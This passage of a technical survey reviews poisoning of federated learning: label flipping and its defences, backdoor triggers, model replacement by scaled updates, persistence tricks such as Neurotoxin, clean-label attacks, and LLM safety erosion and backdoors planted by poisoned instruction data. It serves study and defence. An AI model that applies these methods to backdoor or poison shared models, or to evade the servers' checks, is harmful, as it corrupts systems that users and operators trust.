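If an attack lowers the recall of one class s from rₛ to rₛ′ and leaves the others alone, accuracy falls by

βₛ(rₛ − rₛ′) ≤ βₛrₛ ≤ βₛ

If the attack does not reduce accuracy on other classes, overall accuracy cannot fall by more than the attacked class's share, which is 2.7 points for trucks. Dahme presents this bound as independent of the model and the attack, but it is independent only of the model.

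The 48 flips changed only 0.5% of all the labels, but they changed 26% of the truck labels, because the training set had only about 182 trucks. That is still well below half, but the large number of cars probably helped the attack, since a model that is unsure about a vehicle is most likely to be right if it guesses "car".

Several of the numbers should be treated with caution. A model that always answered "car" would score about 84.4%, only about three points below the clean model. The unchanged accuracy is also hard to reconcile with a clean model that recognised most trucks, because failing to recognise them would have lowered accuracy by around two points unless other classes improved. The 192 flips reported for the strongest attack exceed the number of trucks in the training set. The success rates are consistent with a test set of 39 trucks, in which each truck changes the rate by 2.6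 points.

Dahme also stamped a white square on the relabelled examples to create a backdoor. The model classified 94.9% of trucks as cars with or without the square, so the square added nothing. As a defence, Dahme proposes a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset, which would reveal any label changed after the owner recorded the fingerprint. In federated training, this would protect an honest client from outsiders, but a malicious client could record the fingerprint after flipping its labels.

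### FoolsGold and clients that are too alike

One attacker may pose as several clients, known as sybils. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) gave each of ten honest clients all the examples of a different handwritten digit, then added sybils that held 1s labelled as 7s. One sybil made the model classify 35.9% of 1s as 7s. Two sybils raised this to 96.2%, because they outnumbered the one honest client that had any 1s. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%.

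The FoolsGold defence relies on the sybils' shared goal. The server adds up each client's updates over time and measures the cosine similarity between every pair of totals, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The comparison uses only the last layer's parameters and can give more weight to the most influential ones. A client's weight in the average is 1 minus its highest similarity to any other client.

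Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and an honest client has a similarity of 0.2 to both. FoolsGold first reduces the honest client's similarity to about 0.04, which is 0.2 × (0.2/0.95), because the sybils match each other more closely than they match the honest client. It then subtracts each client's highest similarity from 1, which gives weights of 0.96 for the honest client and 0.05 for each sybil. The server scales the weights so that the largest is 1, then applies a function that pushes them towards 0 or 1. The honest client ends with a weight of 1 and the sybils with 0.

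FoolsGold prevented the 1-to-7 attack even when 990 sybils faced ten honest clients. With five sybils relabelling 0s as 1s, the attack success rate stayed below 1% whether the clients held single classes, even mixtures or something in between. These tests compared only current updates, not running totals. The defence did worst against a single malicious client, because there was no second attacker sending similar updates, and in one such test it penalised an honest client instead. An attacker willing to tamper with the updates can also add noise to one sybil's update and subtract it from another's, which makes the two look different without changing their sum.

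The server must see each client's individual update, which rules out secure aggregation. It must also compare every pair of updates, so the work grows with the square of the number of clients. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) identifies another obstacle to large deployments, the memory needed to store the models.

In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) later found that FoolsGold did much worse when 100 clients held similar digits. It penalised honest clients for resembling one another, and the attack succeeded almost every time. FoolsGold worked well on film reviews and on evenly divided CIFAR-10, where honest updates differed more. It therefore needs honest clients' updates to differ from one another more than the attackers' updates do.

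### LFighter and the two classes in conflict

Jebreel and colleagues based LFighter on the theory's prediction that, in the last layer, a flipped label changes only the rows for the source and target classes. They had one client train a large image network twice, first honestly and then with its cat images relabelled as dogs. The attack was hard to see in the full updates of 11 million parameters, which had almost the same length and were only 0.41 degrees apart. It was obvious in the rows for cats and dogs, where the lengths were 23 and 64 and the angle was 115 degrees.

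The server infers which classes are under attack. It adds up the size of the clients' gradients for each output and takes the two outputs with the largest totals as the likely source and target. It then sorts the clients into two groups by their gradients for those outputs. Malicious clients tend to form the smaller and tighter group, so the server scores each group by multiplying its share of the clients by a measure of how widely its gradients spread. It discards the group with the lower score and averages the rest. The server discards one group even when nobody is attacking.

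If each client holds only one class, honest clients form a separate group for each class. LFighter then uses a clustering method that chooses the number of groups itself. Clients that relabel 7s as 1s end up near the honest clients with 1s, and the server discards the smaller of two groups that push the model toward the same output. It also discards any client that fits no group. Someone must first determine how uneven the data is, for example by asking clients which classes they hold.

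The tests used 100 clients for MNIST and 20 each for CIFAR-10 and film reviews, with up to half the clients malicious. LFighter kept source-class accuracy high throughout, even when each MNIST client held images of only one digit. The median did badly in that case because it discarded most of the honest clients' information. When MNIST was divided evenly, the plain average also resisted the attack fairly well, so that test is weak evidence of a defence's value. On the two larger networks, LFighter took less time than every other defence except FoolsGold.

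LFighter relies on there being two conflicting classes. In *AntiFLipper*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) tested it against clients that swapped all ten classes in pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on). With 40% of clients malicious and moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data, LFighter found only 46% of the attackers. It found all of them on even data, so the pairwise swaps alone do not explain the failure.

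### AntiFLipper and reports from the clients

AntiFLipper uses information that only the clients have. Before training, each client tests the global model on its own examples and reports how many examples it has in each class and how many of those the model got right. A client with flipped labels should report low accuracy, because the model's correct answers don't match the flipped labels. But an honest client with many difficult examples will also report low accuracy.

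The server therefore pools the reports to estimate the model's accuracy on each class, then calculates the accuracy each client should have reported given its mix of classes. Suppose the model classifies 90% of circles and 60% of donuts correctly. An honest client with 20 circles and 80 donuts should report 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%, so a report of 66% is not suspicious. If an attacker with the same drawings swaps the two labels, its data appears to contain 80 circles and 20 donuts, and the server calculates an expected accuracy of 84%. The model agrees with the swapped labels only when it mistakes one shape for the other. If it classifies 5% of circles as donuts and 30% of donuts as circles, the attacker reports 25%, which is 59 points below the expected accuracy.

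Each client has a trust score, which falls when the client's gap is worse than average and rises when it is better. Because the reports could be false, the server also checks whether the client's last-layer update points in roughly the same direction as the median update. The server flags a client for low trust or an unusual direction, and can exclude it after six flags. It excludes at most 40% of all clients and weights the rest by trust.

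Rahman and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, eight of them malicious. In one of the methods, FLTrust, the server trains on a small root set and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to its own. Moderate and severe unevenness correspond to Dirichlet parameters of 1 and 0.1. Each cell gives the model's accuracy, the share of attackers excluded, and the share of honest clients wrongly excluded.

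| Method | Even data | Moderately uneven | Severely uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 42.1% | 44.2% | 43.8% |
| FLTrust | 63.1%; 79%; 50% | 69.2%; 92%; 44% | 39.3%; 58%; 53% |
| LFighter | 73.2%; 100%; 0% | 59.0%; 46%; 8% | 41.6%; 21%; 28% |
| AntiFLipper | 73.3%; 100%; 0% | 72.0%; 100%; 0% | 49.1%; 96%; 0% |

With eight attackers, AntiFLipper excluded no honest clients. This was partly because it could exclude at most eight clients, so after excluding all the attackers it could not exclude anyone else. With fewer attackers, it wrongly excluded one or two honest clients in some runs.

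Correcting for each client's mixture helped. In severely uneven training without attackers, judging clients by their uncorrected reports excluded 18.3 of the 20 on average and reduced accuracy to 16.3%. AntiFLipper excluded nobody, but its trust weights still gave lower accuracy than an equal-weight average (54.3% against 57.6%). Detection can also reduce accuracy more than the attack does. When attackers flipped only a quarter of their labels, AntiFLipper found them all, but the plain average was more accurate (73.6% against 72.1%) because it kept the attackers' correctly labelled examples.

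An attacker can also lie by reporting the model's accuracy on the original labels. On moderately uneven data, the check on update directions still caught every attacker. On severely uneven data, the method found only one in 24, and accuracy was no better than with a plain average. With such data, honest updates already point in many directions, and when attackers hold most of a class, their own reports largely determine the accuracy the server expects.

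The report adds 84 bytes per round, and the extra test adds about 7% to a client's training time. In a matched benchmark, the server's work took 173 milliseconds per round, compared with 183 for a plain average, 214 for LFighter and 4,109 for Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates. The reports reveal how many examples of each class a client holds, which may be sensitive.

### Trusted rounds and trusted data

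Another recent defence, *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025), assumes that the first rounds contain no attackers. The server groups the updates by cosine similarity, treats the largest dense group as honest and records the mean and variance of its similarity scores. In later rounds it leaves out updates whose scores fall too far from that baseline. In tests on uneven tabular and image data, this improved accuracy on the attacked class by 43% to 65%. The method is suited to stopping attackers who arrive late, when Tolpegin and colleagues found that poisoning does the most lasting harm. An attacker present from the start could become part of the baseline, and an honest client that joins later with rare data could look abnormal.

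A server with its own clean examples, called a root set, can test each client's model directly. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) calculate every model's error on the root set, split the models into a low-error and a high-error group, and average only the low-error group. In tests with ten clients on three image datasets, this method beat the plain average, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum against inverse flips. It needs only one honest client and no estimate of the number of attackers, but the server must test every model in every round.

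The defence also assumes that honest clients have similar data. A hospital that sees mostly rare diseases could produce a model with a high error on a typical test set, and the server would then discard that model along with the poisoned ones. Nguyen and colleagues set a similar condition for another defence that uses trusted data. They recommend it when data differs between clients, but only if the trusted examples resemble the data the model will be used on.

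*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) reports detection rates for label flipping of about 0.95 on a collection of tweets and close to 1 on synthetic data, when 10% to 40% of clients were malicious. On the synthetic data, Krum and the median also kept accuracy at about 0.87 to 0.90 under six kinds of attack, compared with 0.92 without an attack, so a high detection rate could improve the final model only slightly.

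### Auditing labels when someone can open the files

If an outsider alters an honest client's labels, the client can check each label against its picture. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) tested such audits on pooled CIFAR-10 data against FLIP, an earlier attack by other researchers that plants a backdoor without altering any image. The attacker trains models on pictures that contain a trigger, then chooses labels for the clean pictures so that training on them changes a new model's parameters in a similar way. Flipping 1,500 of the 50,000 labels made the new model give the attacker's chosen label on 99.7% of source-class test pictures with the trigger.

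One audit counts how many of a picture's 20 nearest neighbours have a different label. Its results depended on which features it used to measure nearness. With the internal features of a model trained on the poisoned labels, it ranked a flipped example above a clean one only 55% of the time for dogs and cats, barely better than chance. With features from DINOv2, a public image model not trained on those labels, it did so 97% of the time.

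Dey and Islam then retrained the model on the examples each audit kept. Their best audit compared each picture with the average features of every class. It removed the attack on one pair of classes, trucks and deer, after deleting 6% of the data, but about a quarter of the attack survived on three harder pairs. A rival method had higher detection scores on two of the four pairs but left more than twice as much of the attack in place.

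### Harmful answers in shared language models

Label flipping has a close counterpart in instruction tuning, where a language model learns from pairs of requests and answers instead of examples labeled from a fixed list of classes. A malicious client can leave the requests unchanged and supply bad answers.

In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) tested data poisoning on Llama2-7B, an open model released in 2023. Seven of the ten clients trained on ordinary conversations, and the other three trained on harmful requests with compliant answers. These answers came either from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, or from another language model that the attacker prompted to write them. Each client had 500 examples. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three clients, which trained a small set of added parameters instead of the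 whole model.

The researchers then gave the tuned model harmful requests from a standard test set, and a second language model judged whether its answers were safe. When the honest clients used conversations from LMSYS-Chat, 66.2% of answers were safe without an attack. This fell to 26.0% with the BeaverTails answers and 11.4% with the generated ones. General helpfulness scores barely changed, from 4.19 without an attack to 4.14 and 4.19 under the two attacks, so a server could not have detected the damage by measuring helpfulness alone. In a test with 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, the share of safe answers fell from 54.6% to 9.4%.

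Six existing defences, including Krum, the median and FoolsGold, barely helped. Across four combinations of honest and harmful data, they raised the share of safe answers by at most 5.4 points. A cruder measure, which searches answers for set phrases, showed gains of up to 15 points. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to similarities in how honest and malicious clients train the model. Honest clients teach it to answer ordinary requests directly and in detail, and malicious clients teach it to answer harmful requests the same way. The honest and malicious updates did not form separate groups, and in one test Krum gave two honest clients no weight.

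Their alternative is to repair the finished model. The server tunes it for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples, which pair harmful requests with safe answers and ordinary requests with helpful ones. After the BeaverTails attack, examples written by a separate language model raised the share of safe answers to 84.2%, higher than without the attack, and helpfulness was 4.23. When the damaged model generated the examples, the share of safe answers reached 72.9% but helpfulness fell to 3.73. The repair can be done without identifying the malicious clients, but only if the server's operator knows which behaviour to repair. These safety examples would probably not correct a client's false answers to ordinary factual questions.

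## Experiments on hidden triggers

Ye and colleagues could repair their language model because they knew which behaviour to correct, which the operator of a model with a backdoor usually doesn't. Researchers have tested how attackers can plant a trigger in a shared model, how long it lasts and how a server might detect it.

### How a network learns a trigger

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the basic method, using pooled data. They added a few bright pixels to the bottom-right corner of some handwritten digits and raised the label of each by one, so that a marked 3 had the label 4. They trained a network on the marked and ordinary digits together. It gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of marked test digits. Its error on unmarked digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for an honestly trained network. The attack still worked when marked images made up only 10%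 of the training set.

Clean accuracy barely moves because the network can learn the trigger as a separate feature. Suppose the last layer of a doodle classifier has a feature t that is 1 when a drawing carries the trigger mark and 0 otherwise. Training on marked drawings labeled "donut" increases the weight that connects t to the donut score. Unmarked drawings don't change that weight, because its gradient is multiplied by t, which is 0. If the weight reaches 6, an unmarked circle that scores 4 for circle and 1 for donut keeps those scores, so the model still classifies it as a circle. Adding the mark raises its donut score to 7, and the model classifies it as a donut.

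The attacker also needs ordinary examples. A network trained only on marked drawings labelled "donut" could fit them by raising the donut score of every drawing, which would ruin its accuracy on unmarked drawings. Adding correctly labelled, unmarked drawings to the training data penalises that shortcut.

Real networks can come close to this simplified picture. In a network that Gu and colleagues trained to recognise US traffic signs, three groups of neurons responded only when the trigger was present. With a yellow square as the trigger, the network classified 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it. Average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. Breaking accuracy down by class can therefore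 expose some backdoors.

### Why averaging weakens data-only backdoors

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) tried the BadNets method in simulated federated training. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Malicious clients added a pixel pattern to five of the 64 images in each batch and relabelled those five as birds. With poisoned data alone, the global model classified 10% of images with the pattern as birds, which is no better than chance because a tenth of the images really were birds.

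Averaging dilutes the poisoned update in the round when it is submitted, and honest training then overwrites much of what remains. In a real network, the parameters that detect the mark usually help with other inputs too, so honest updates change them. This doesn't happen in the simplified example, where honest clients never change the weight on t because none of their drawings contain the mark.

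Bagdasaryan and colleagues also used natural features as triggers. For example, the attacker wanted the model to classify cars with green paint or racing stripes as birds. The attacker only has to mislabel training pictures and doesn't need to alter any pictures, either in training or later. Poisoned data could plant these backdoors, but the attacker needed to control about 20% of the clients.

Their other task was word prediction on Reddit posts, with about 80,000 users as clients and 100 in each round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a certain sentence with a chosen word, such as a brand name. The paper gives two figures for how many malicious clients a data-only attack needs to succeed half the time: 400, or 0.5% of clients, in the introduction, and 2.5%, which would be about 2,000, in the results section.

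### Scaling an update to replace the model

The main attack in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* is model replacement, a hybrid that changes the update as well as the data. The attacker trains a model X that performs well on ordinary inputs and also contains the backdoor. It then enlarges the difference between X and the current global model G. If m clients have equal weight, the attacker sends

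G + m(X − G)

Averaging divides the attacker's change by m, which cancels the enlargement. Suppose there are ten clients (m = 10), and one parameter is 0.30 in the global model and 0.50 in X. Sending X itself would move the average by only 0.02. The attacker instead sends 2.30, which moves the average by 0.20, to 0.50. The attack works best late in training, when the honest clients' changes are small and roughly cancel each other out.

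A single scaled update immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without reducing clean accuracy. Over repeated rounds, an attacker controlling 1% of the image clients did as well as one who controlled 20% but could only poison data. In word prediction, about eight malicious clients were enough to succeed half the time. Model replacement also worked with the pixel-pattern trigger that had failed with data poisoning alone, although the attacker needed 20,000 ordinary images to stop the model from classifying most pictures as birds. The success rates for natural image triggers are less informative than they look, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested rotated and cropped versions of only three pictures for each trigger.

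Scaling makes the attack easier to notice. The attackers multiplied their changes by 100, so a server that sees individual updates could look for unusually long ones. Secure aggregation would hide them. An attacker who knows how the server judges updates can also include that test in its training, by minimising

α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_anomaly

where L_class is the model's error on ordinary and backdoor examples, L_anomaly measures how unusual the update looks, and α sets the balance between them. The result looks more like an honest update, but the attacker may have to accept a weaker backdoor.

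### The dispute over norm limits and rare inputs

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, replied that a simple limit on the length of updates could stop model replacement. They used digits written by 3,383 people, each treated as a client, and picked 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. Unlike in the earlier experiments, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the attacked inputs.

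The server used norm clipping, which shortens any update longer than a limit M. If Δ is the update and ‖Δ‖ its length, the server replaces it with

Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M)

In most rounds, at least 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Limiting updates to a length of 3 largely stopped the attack and hardly affected ordinary accuracy, even though the attackers knew the limit and trained to stay within it. They had to multiply their change by 30 for it to survive averaging, so they could move their own model by only 0.1 before scaling. A limit of 5 was too loose by itself, but it worked better when the server also added a little random noise to each parameter.

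The attack was much less effective when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious. Backdoors that covered more people's handwriting were also harder to plant, partly because honest clients had correct examples that could undo them.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, responded by using "edge cases", inputs that honest clients rarely have. They labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s. The rare input acts as the trigger. The attacker can use poisoned data alone, mixing edge cases with ordinary examples and training normally. The attacks were weak when the dataset contained too few edge cases or only edge cases, which may help explain why earlier data-only attacks had failed.

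When one attacker took part in every tenth round, the data-only attack got past norm clipping and a rule based on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. On images, it usually failed against Krum and Multi-Krum because its updates were too far from the others. Wang and colleagues then made a hybrid that repeatedly pulled the attacker's model back towards the global model during training. With careful tuning, the hybrid got past all five defences they tested, including the addition of light noise. Krum even strengthened the attack, because the rule could select the attacker's update and discard all the honest ones.

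Edge cases are hard to notice because ordinary test sets don't contain them. Wang and colleagues also proved that checking whether a network differs anywhere from the correct labelling is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. A server may still be able to find particular backdoors.

Defences that reject unusual updates can harm honest clients whose data resembles the attacker's. When ten honest clients held correctly labelled images of Southwest planes, Krum never selected any of those clients' updates. Adding more noise stopped the backdoor, but reduced accuracy on Southwest planes more than on planes in general.

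The two results are compatible, because Sun and colleagues attacked inputs that honest clients also had, while Wang and colleagues mostly attacked inputs that honest clients lacked. When honest clients held half of the edge cases, with correct labels, the attack weakened but still worked fairly well. Few people will submit such rare inputs, which limits the harm, but those people may belong to the same small group, such as people with an uncommon style of handwriting.

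### Splitting the trigger among clients

In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) divided one trigger among several malicious clients. In the doodle task, four clients could each train on a different quarter of the white corner pattern, always with the label "donut". The attacker would later put the whole pattern on a drawing. In the paper's experiments, the complete trigger worked better than any of its parts, although no client had trained on the complete trigger.

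Someone inspecting one client's files would find only a fragment of the trigger. The attackers' updates are probably less alike than if they all used the same pattern, which would help them evade FoolsGold. Xie and colleagues report that the split-trigger attack got past both FoolsGold and a geometric-median rule.

Some tests used ordinary poisoned updates in every round, and others used updates scaled by 100. In the repeated attack on handwritten digits, all four attackers took part in every round of ten clients, so 40% of each round's participants were malicious, a far larger share than in the edge-case experiments.

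The split trigger also lasted longer. Fifty rounds after a scaled attack on the digits, its success rate was still 89%, compared with 21% when one client had used the complete trigger. The comparison favours the split attack because its four clients each sent a scaled update in a different round, while the other attacker sent only one, although the total number of altered pixels was about the same.

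### What remains after the attacker leaves

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors faded at different speeds. They suggested that honest clients were more likely to overwrite a trigger that resembled their own data, such as a green car or a common phrase. *Neurotoxin* builds on the same idea, but targets parameters that honest clients rarely change instead of using rare inputs.

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack in which the attacker finds the parameters that moved most in the latest update to the global model, for example the top 1%, and then trains on poisoned data without changing them. The remaining parameters tend to change less in later rounds, so honest clients are slower to erase the backdoor. This is another hybrid, since the attacker must control the training software as well as poison the data.

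The researchers tested the attack on word prediction with Reddit posts, using 8,000 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The attacker took part in 80 rounds and taught the model to complete phrases about people's skin colour with insults. The server clipped long updates throughout. The table shows how many rounds passed after the attacker left before the attack's success rate fell below 50%.

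| Words in the trigger | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 78 | 123 |
| Two | 54 | 93 |
| One | 32 | 122 |

A single common word is a difficult trigger because honest clients keep training on it. Neurotoxin helped most with this kind of trigger, making the backdoor last almost four times as long.

In another test, noise made both attacks last fewer rounds, cutting the ordinary attack from 17 to 13 and Neurotoxin from 70 to 41. The proportionally larger effect on Neurotoxin makes sense because the parameters it targets would otherwise change very little. A defence that updates only the most active parameters, almost the opposite of those Neurotoxin targets, weakened the attack but didn't stop it completely. Neurotoxin also evaded a detector that flags gradients unlike those from ordinary data, probably because the attacker trained on realistic examples.

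Continued training on clean data therefore may not remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues had already seen this with pooled data, when they kept the early layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign network and retrained the last ones on clean Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) still treats fading as a serious obstacle for a lone attacker, because later rounds may gradually erase the backdoor. It also notes that one client needs more poisoned data to influence the global model, which makes it easier to detect. It describes model replacement as less realistic because the attacker needs more control over the process.

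In federated transfer learning, the server trains the early layers on public data and then freezes them, so clients can train only the final layers. A client therefore can't teach the early layers to recognise a new trigger. Li, Lan and colleagues knew of no research on backdoors in this setting when they wrote *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning* (2025).

Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues (2026), in *Let's focus*, got around the restriction by fitting the trigger to the fixed layers. The attacker finds the parts of a picture that most influence the model, then adjusts the pixels there until training on the altered picture would change the model in nearly the same direction as training on a real example of the target class. One malicious client can do this by changing only its data. The attack succeeded about 80% of the time on average across nine image and text datasets,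 and 96.7% of the time in the best case. None of the six defences tested stopped it in every setting. The trigger can be visible, though the researchers also made a version that limits the visible change.

This result qualifies the finding that averaging defeats data-only backdoors. A conventional pixel pattern requires the shared model to learn something new, whereas Arazzi and colleagues' trigger uses features the model already recognises and that honest clients cannot retrain.

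### Clipping, noise and clustering

Norm clipping worked less well in later tests than in Sun and colleagues', especially on text. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping reduced a backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26% without lowering ordinary accuracy. But three word-prediction backdoors trained on Reddit posts still succeeded about 60% to 70% of the time after clipping. Adding light noise lowered two of these rates only from 62% to 57% and from 60% to 55%. On tweets, clipping left a success rate of 43%, and noise lowered it to about 35%.

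The right limit depends on the model and the stage of training. Sun and colleagues tried limits of 3 to 10, whereas *DOPA* (2025), a study of attacks by a single client, used 0.1 and 1.0. Honest updates varied so much early in training that *FTA* (2023) recalculated the limit every round from the average length of the updates, leaving out the longest and shortest. This limit weakened earlier attacks on three image datasets but had much less effect on FTA's own adaptive triggers, which needed only small changes to the model.

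Clipping requires knowing only the length of each update. Under secure aggregation, clients could prove cryptographically that their updates were short enough, but Sun and colleagues noted in 2019 that doing this efficiently was still an open problem. The server can add noise to the combined result without seeing any individual update.

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) combined clustering with clipping and noise. The server first groups the updates by direction and removes those that don't fit the main group, which targets attackers who train heavily on poisoned data. It then clips long updates, which targets model replacement. Finally, it adds noise to weaken any backdoor whose update resembled the honest ones in both direction and length. Removing and shortening the most harmful updates first lets the server add less noise, so the model loses less accuracy.

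FLAME groups client updates without fixing the number of groups in advance. If the server always formed two groups, an attacker could plant two different backdoors in the same round, and the updates carrying one of them might be grouped with the honest updates. The method assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

In tests on image classification, word prediction and intrusion detection, FLAME removed the backdoors with negligible loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. *FTA* later reported that its adaptive triggers broke FLAME and the other defences it tested, even though FLAME's designers had assumed a capable attacker who knew the defence. The conflicting results show how much a defence's measured success depends on which attacks researchers try.

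The server must compare individual updates to form the groups, but ordinary secure aggregation prevents this comparison. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues therefore designed a version that uses secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties calculate a result without revealing their inputs to one another.

### Testing the global model

Trigger reconstruction checks the model itself for a backdoor. For each class, the server searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign ordinary pictures to that class. Getting a clean model to classify a circle as a donut usually requires changing many pixels, but a backdoored model may need only a small mark in the corner. A class with an unusually small pattern is therefore suspicious, and the pattern may resemble the real trigger.

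This method needs the model and some ordinary inputs but no individual updates, so it is compatible with secure aggregation. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that Neural Cleanse, a method of this kind, works only for pixel patterns in image classifiers with few classes. A natural feature such as a racing stripe has no fixed shape or position. Their word predictor had a vocabulary of 50,000 words, so checking every possible answer would take 50,000 searches. These objections are based on the method's design rather than on measured detection rates in federated training.

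Other clients can also help test the model. In BaFFLe, proposed by Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), clients check how well an updated model performs on each class in their own data. The server combines their judgements when deciding whether to accept the update. In tests on CIFAR-10 and handwritten characters, BaFFLe detected all the backdoor attacks but also wrongly flagged some honest updates, at a rate below 5%.

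In BaFFLe, clients check the updated global model, so the server doesn't need to inspect individual updates. The clients don't need to know the trigger, because planting a backdoor can also change how the model treats ordinary inputs. In *BadNets*, for example, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs dropped. But the digit network in the same study showed almost no such change, so a carefully planted backdoor could be harder to detect. The attacker might also be one of the clients checking the model.

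### Text triggers in language models

A text trigger can be an ordinary phrase that users type without knowing about the attack. The word-prediction results above came from an older type of network, but Zhang, Panda and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a language model with about 120 million parameters, on the same Reddit task, again with 8,000 clients and ten per round. The triggers included "People in Athens are", which the attacker wanted the model to complete with words such as "rude". Neurotoxin backdoors lasted longer than ordinary ones in all ten of the study's tasks, including this one. However, GPT-2 is tiny compared with the language models of 2026, and the attack altered the updates as well as the text.

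A trigger would also make the harmful answers in Ye and colleagues' experiments harder to find, because a model that gave them only after a secret phrase could pass a standard safety test.

Attackers may need little text when the data is pooled. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed stayed about the same even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

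Souly and colleagues did not test federated averaging, and their result may not carry over to it. If one client holds all 250 documents, they affect the global model only in rounds when that client takes part, and the server averages that client's update with many others. Honest clients may then erase the backdoor in later rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker who can change only training data would need more malicious clients as the number of honest ones grows. The edge-case experiments suggest that the attacker would need fewer malicious clients if the trigger phrase is absent from honest clients' text than if it is common there.

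## Experiments on altered inputs with plausible labels

Arazzi and colleagues' trigger worked through features that the shared model had already learned. Feature collision, the clean-label attack shown earlier on a drawing of a circle, also works through learned features, but it doesn't need a trigger or a wrong label.

### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, described the attack for pooled training. The attacker chooses a target t, which the model should misclassify, and a base b, an ordinary example of the class the model should answer instead. The poison is the input x that minimises

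‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the list of features that the network passes to its last layer. The first term pulls the poison towards the target's features, the second keeps its pixels close to the base, and β sets the balance. In the earlier example, t is the donut and b the circle.

Both terms can be small because many tiny pixel changes add up. Suppose a feature is a sum over 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 1 or −1, and its value is 100 higher for the donut than for the circle. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign closes the gap. The formula gives this solution when β is close to 0. When β is 10,000, the changes are half as large, so half of the gap remains. Real features are not simple sums, so the attacker works in small steps. Each step moves the features towards the target's, then moves the pixels part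 of the way back to the base.

Training on the poison shifts the class boundary until the poison is on the circle side, and the donut usually ends up on that side too.

The attacker must have the target and know the network and its parameters, because calculating the poison requires f and its gradient. They don't need to see the other training data or control the labels. Shafahi and colleagues consider it realistic that an attacker would know the network, because many developers build on public ones.

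One experiment trained only the last layer of a public image network, using 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish. It was run 1,099 times, each with a different target image and one poisoned training image, and the model misclassified every target. On average, overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, and the decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees. The perfect success rate depended partly on the small dataset, because the layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 examples and could accommodate any single image.

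The attack was much harder when training updated all the layers. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers adjusted so that the poison's features moved back among those of its own class, and the decision boundary hardly rotated. Shafahi and colleagues then used about 50 poisons, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, and succeeded up to 60% of the time.

### Matching gradients in federated training

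Federated training usually resembles the harder case, since clients normally train every layer. Honest clients also keep changing the features after the attacker calculates the poison, and averaging dilutes the poison's effect.

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* rules out clean-label poisoning in this setting because the attacker would lack the global parameters during training. That claim is too strong for ordinary federated averaging, where a client receives those parameters in every round it joins and lacks only those of later rounds. But an experiment in the same paper suggests that dilution is a serious obstacle. One malicious client added mislabeled copies of the target itself to its clothing images. With ten clients per round, even 1,000 copies did not change how the global model classified the target.

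Yang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Clean-label poisoning attacks on federated learning IoT*, report much greater success with a different method, gradient matching. Let g_t be the gradient from training on the target with the attacker's label, and g_p the gradient from training on the poisoned pictures with their correct labels. The attacker alters the pictures to minimise

1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

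The attack's loss is zero when the gradient from the poison points the same way as the gradient from the mislabelled target, so that training on the poison has much the same effect as training on that target. The attack may change each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels.

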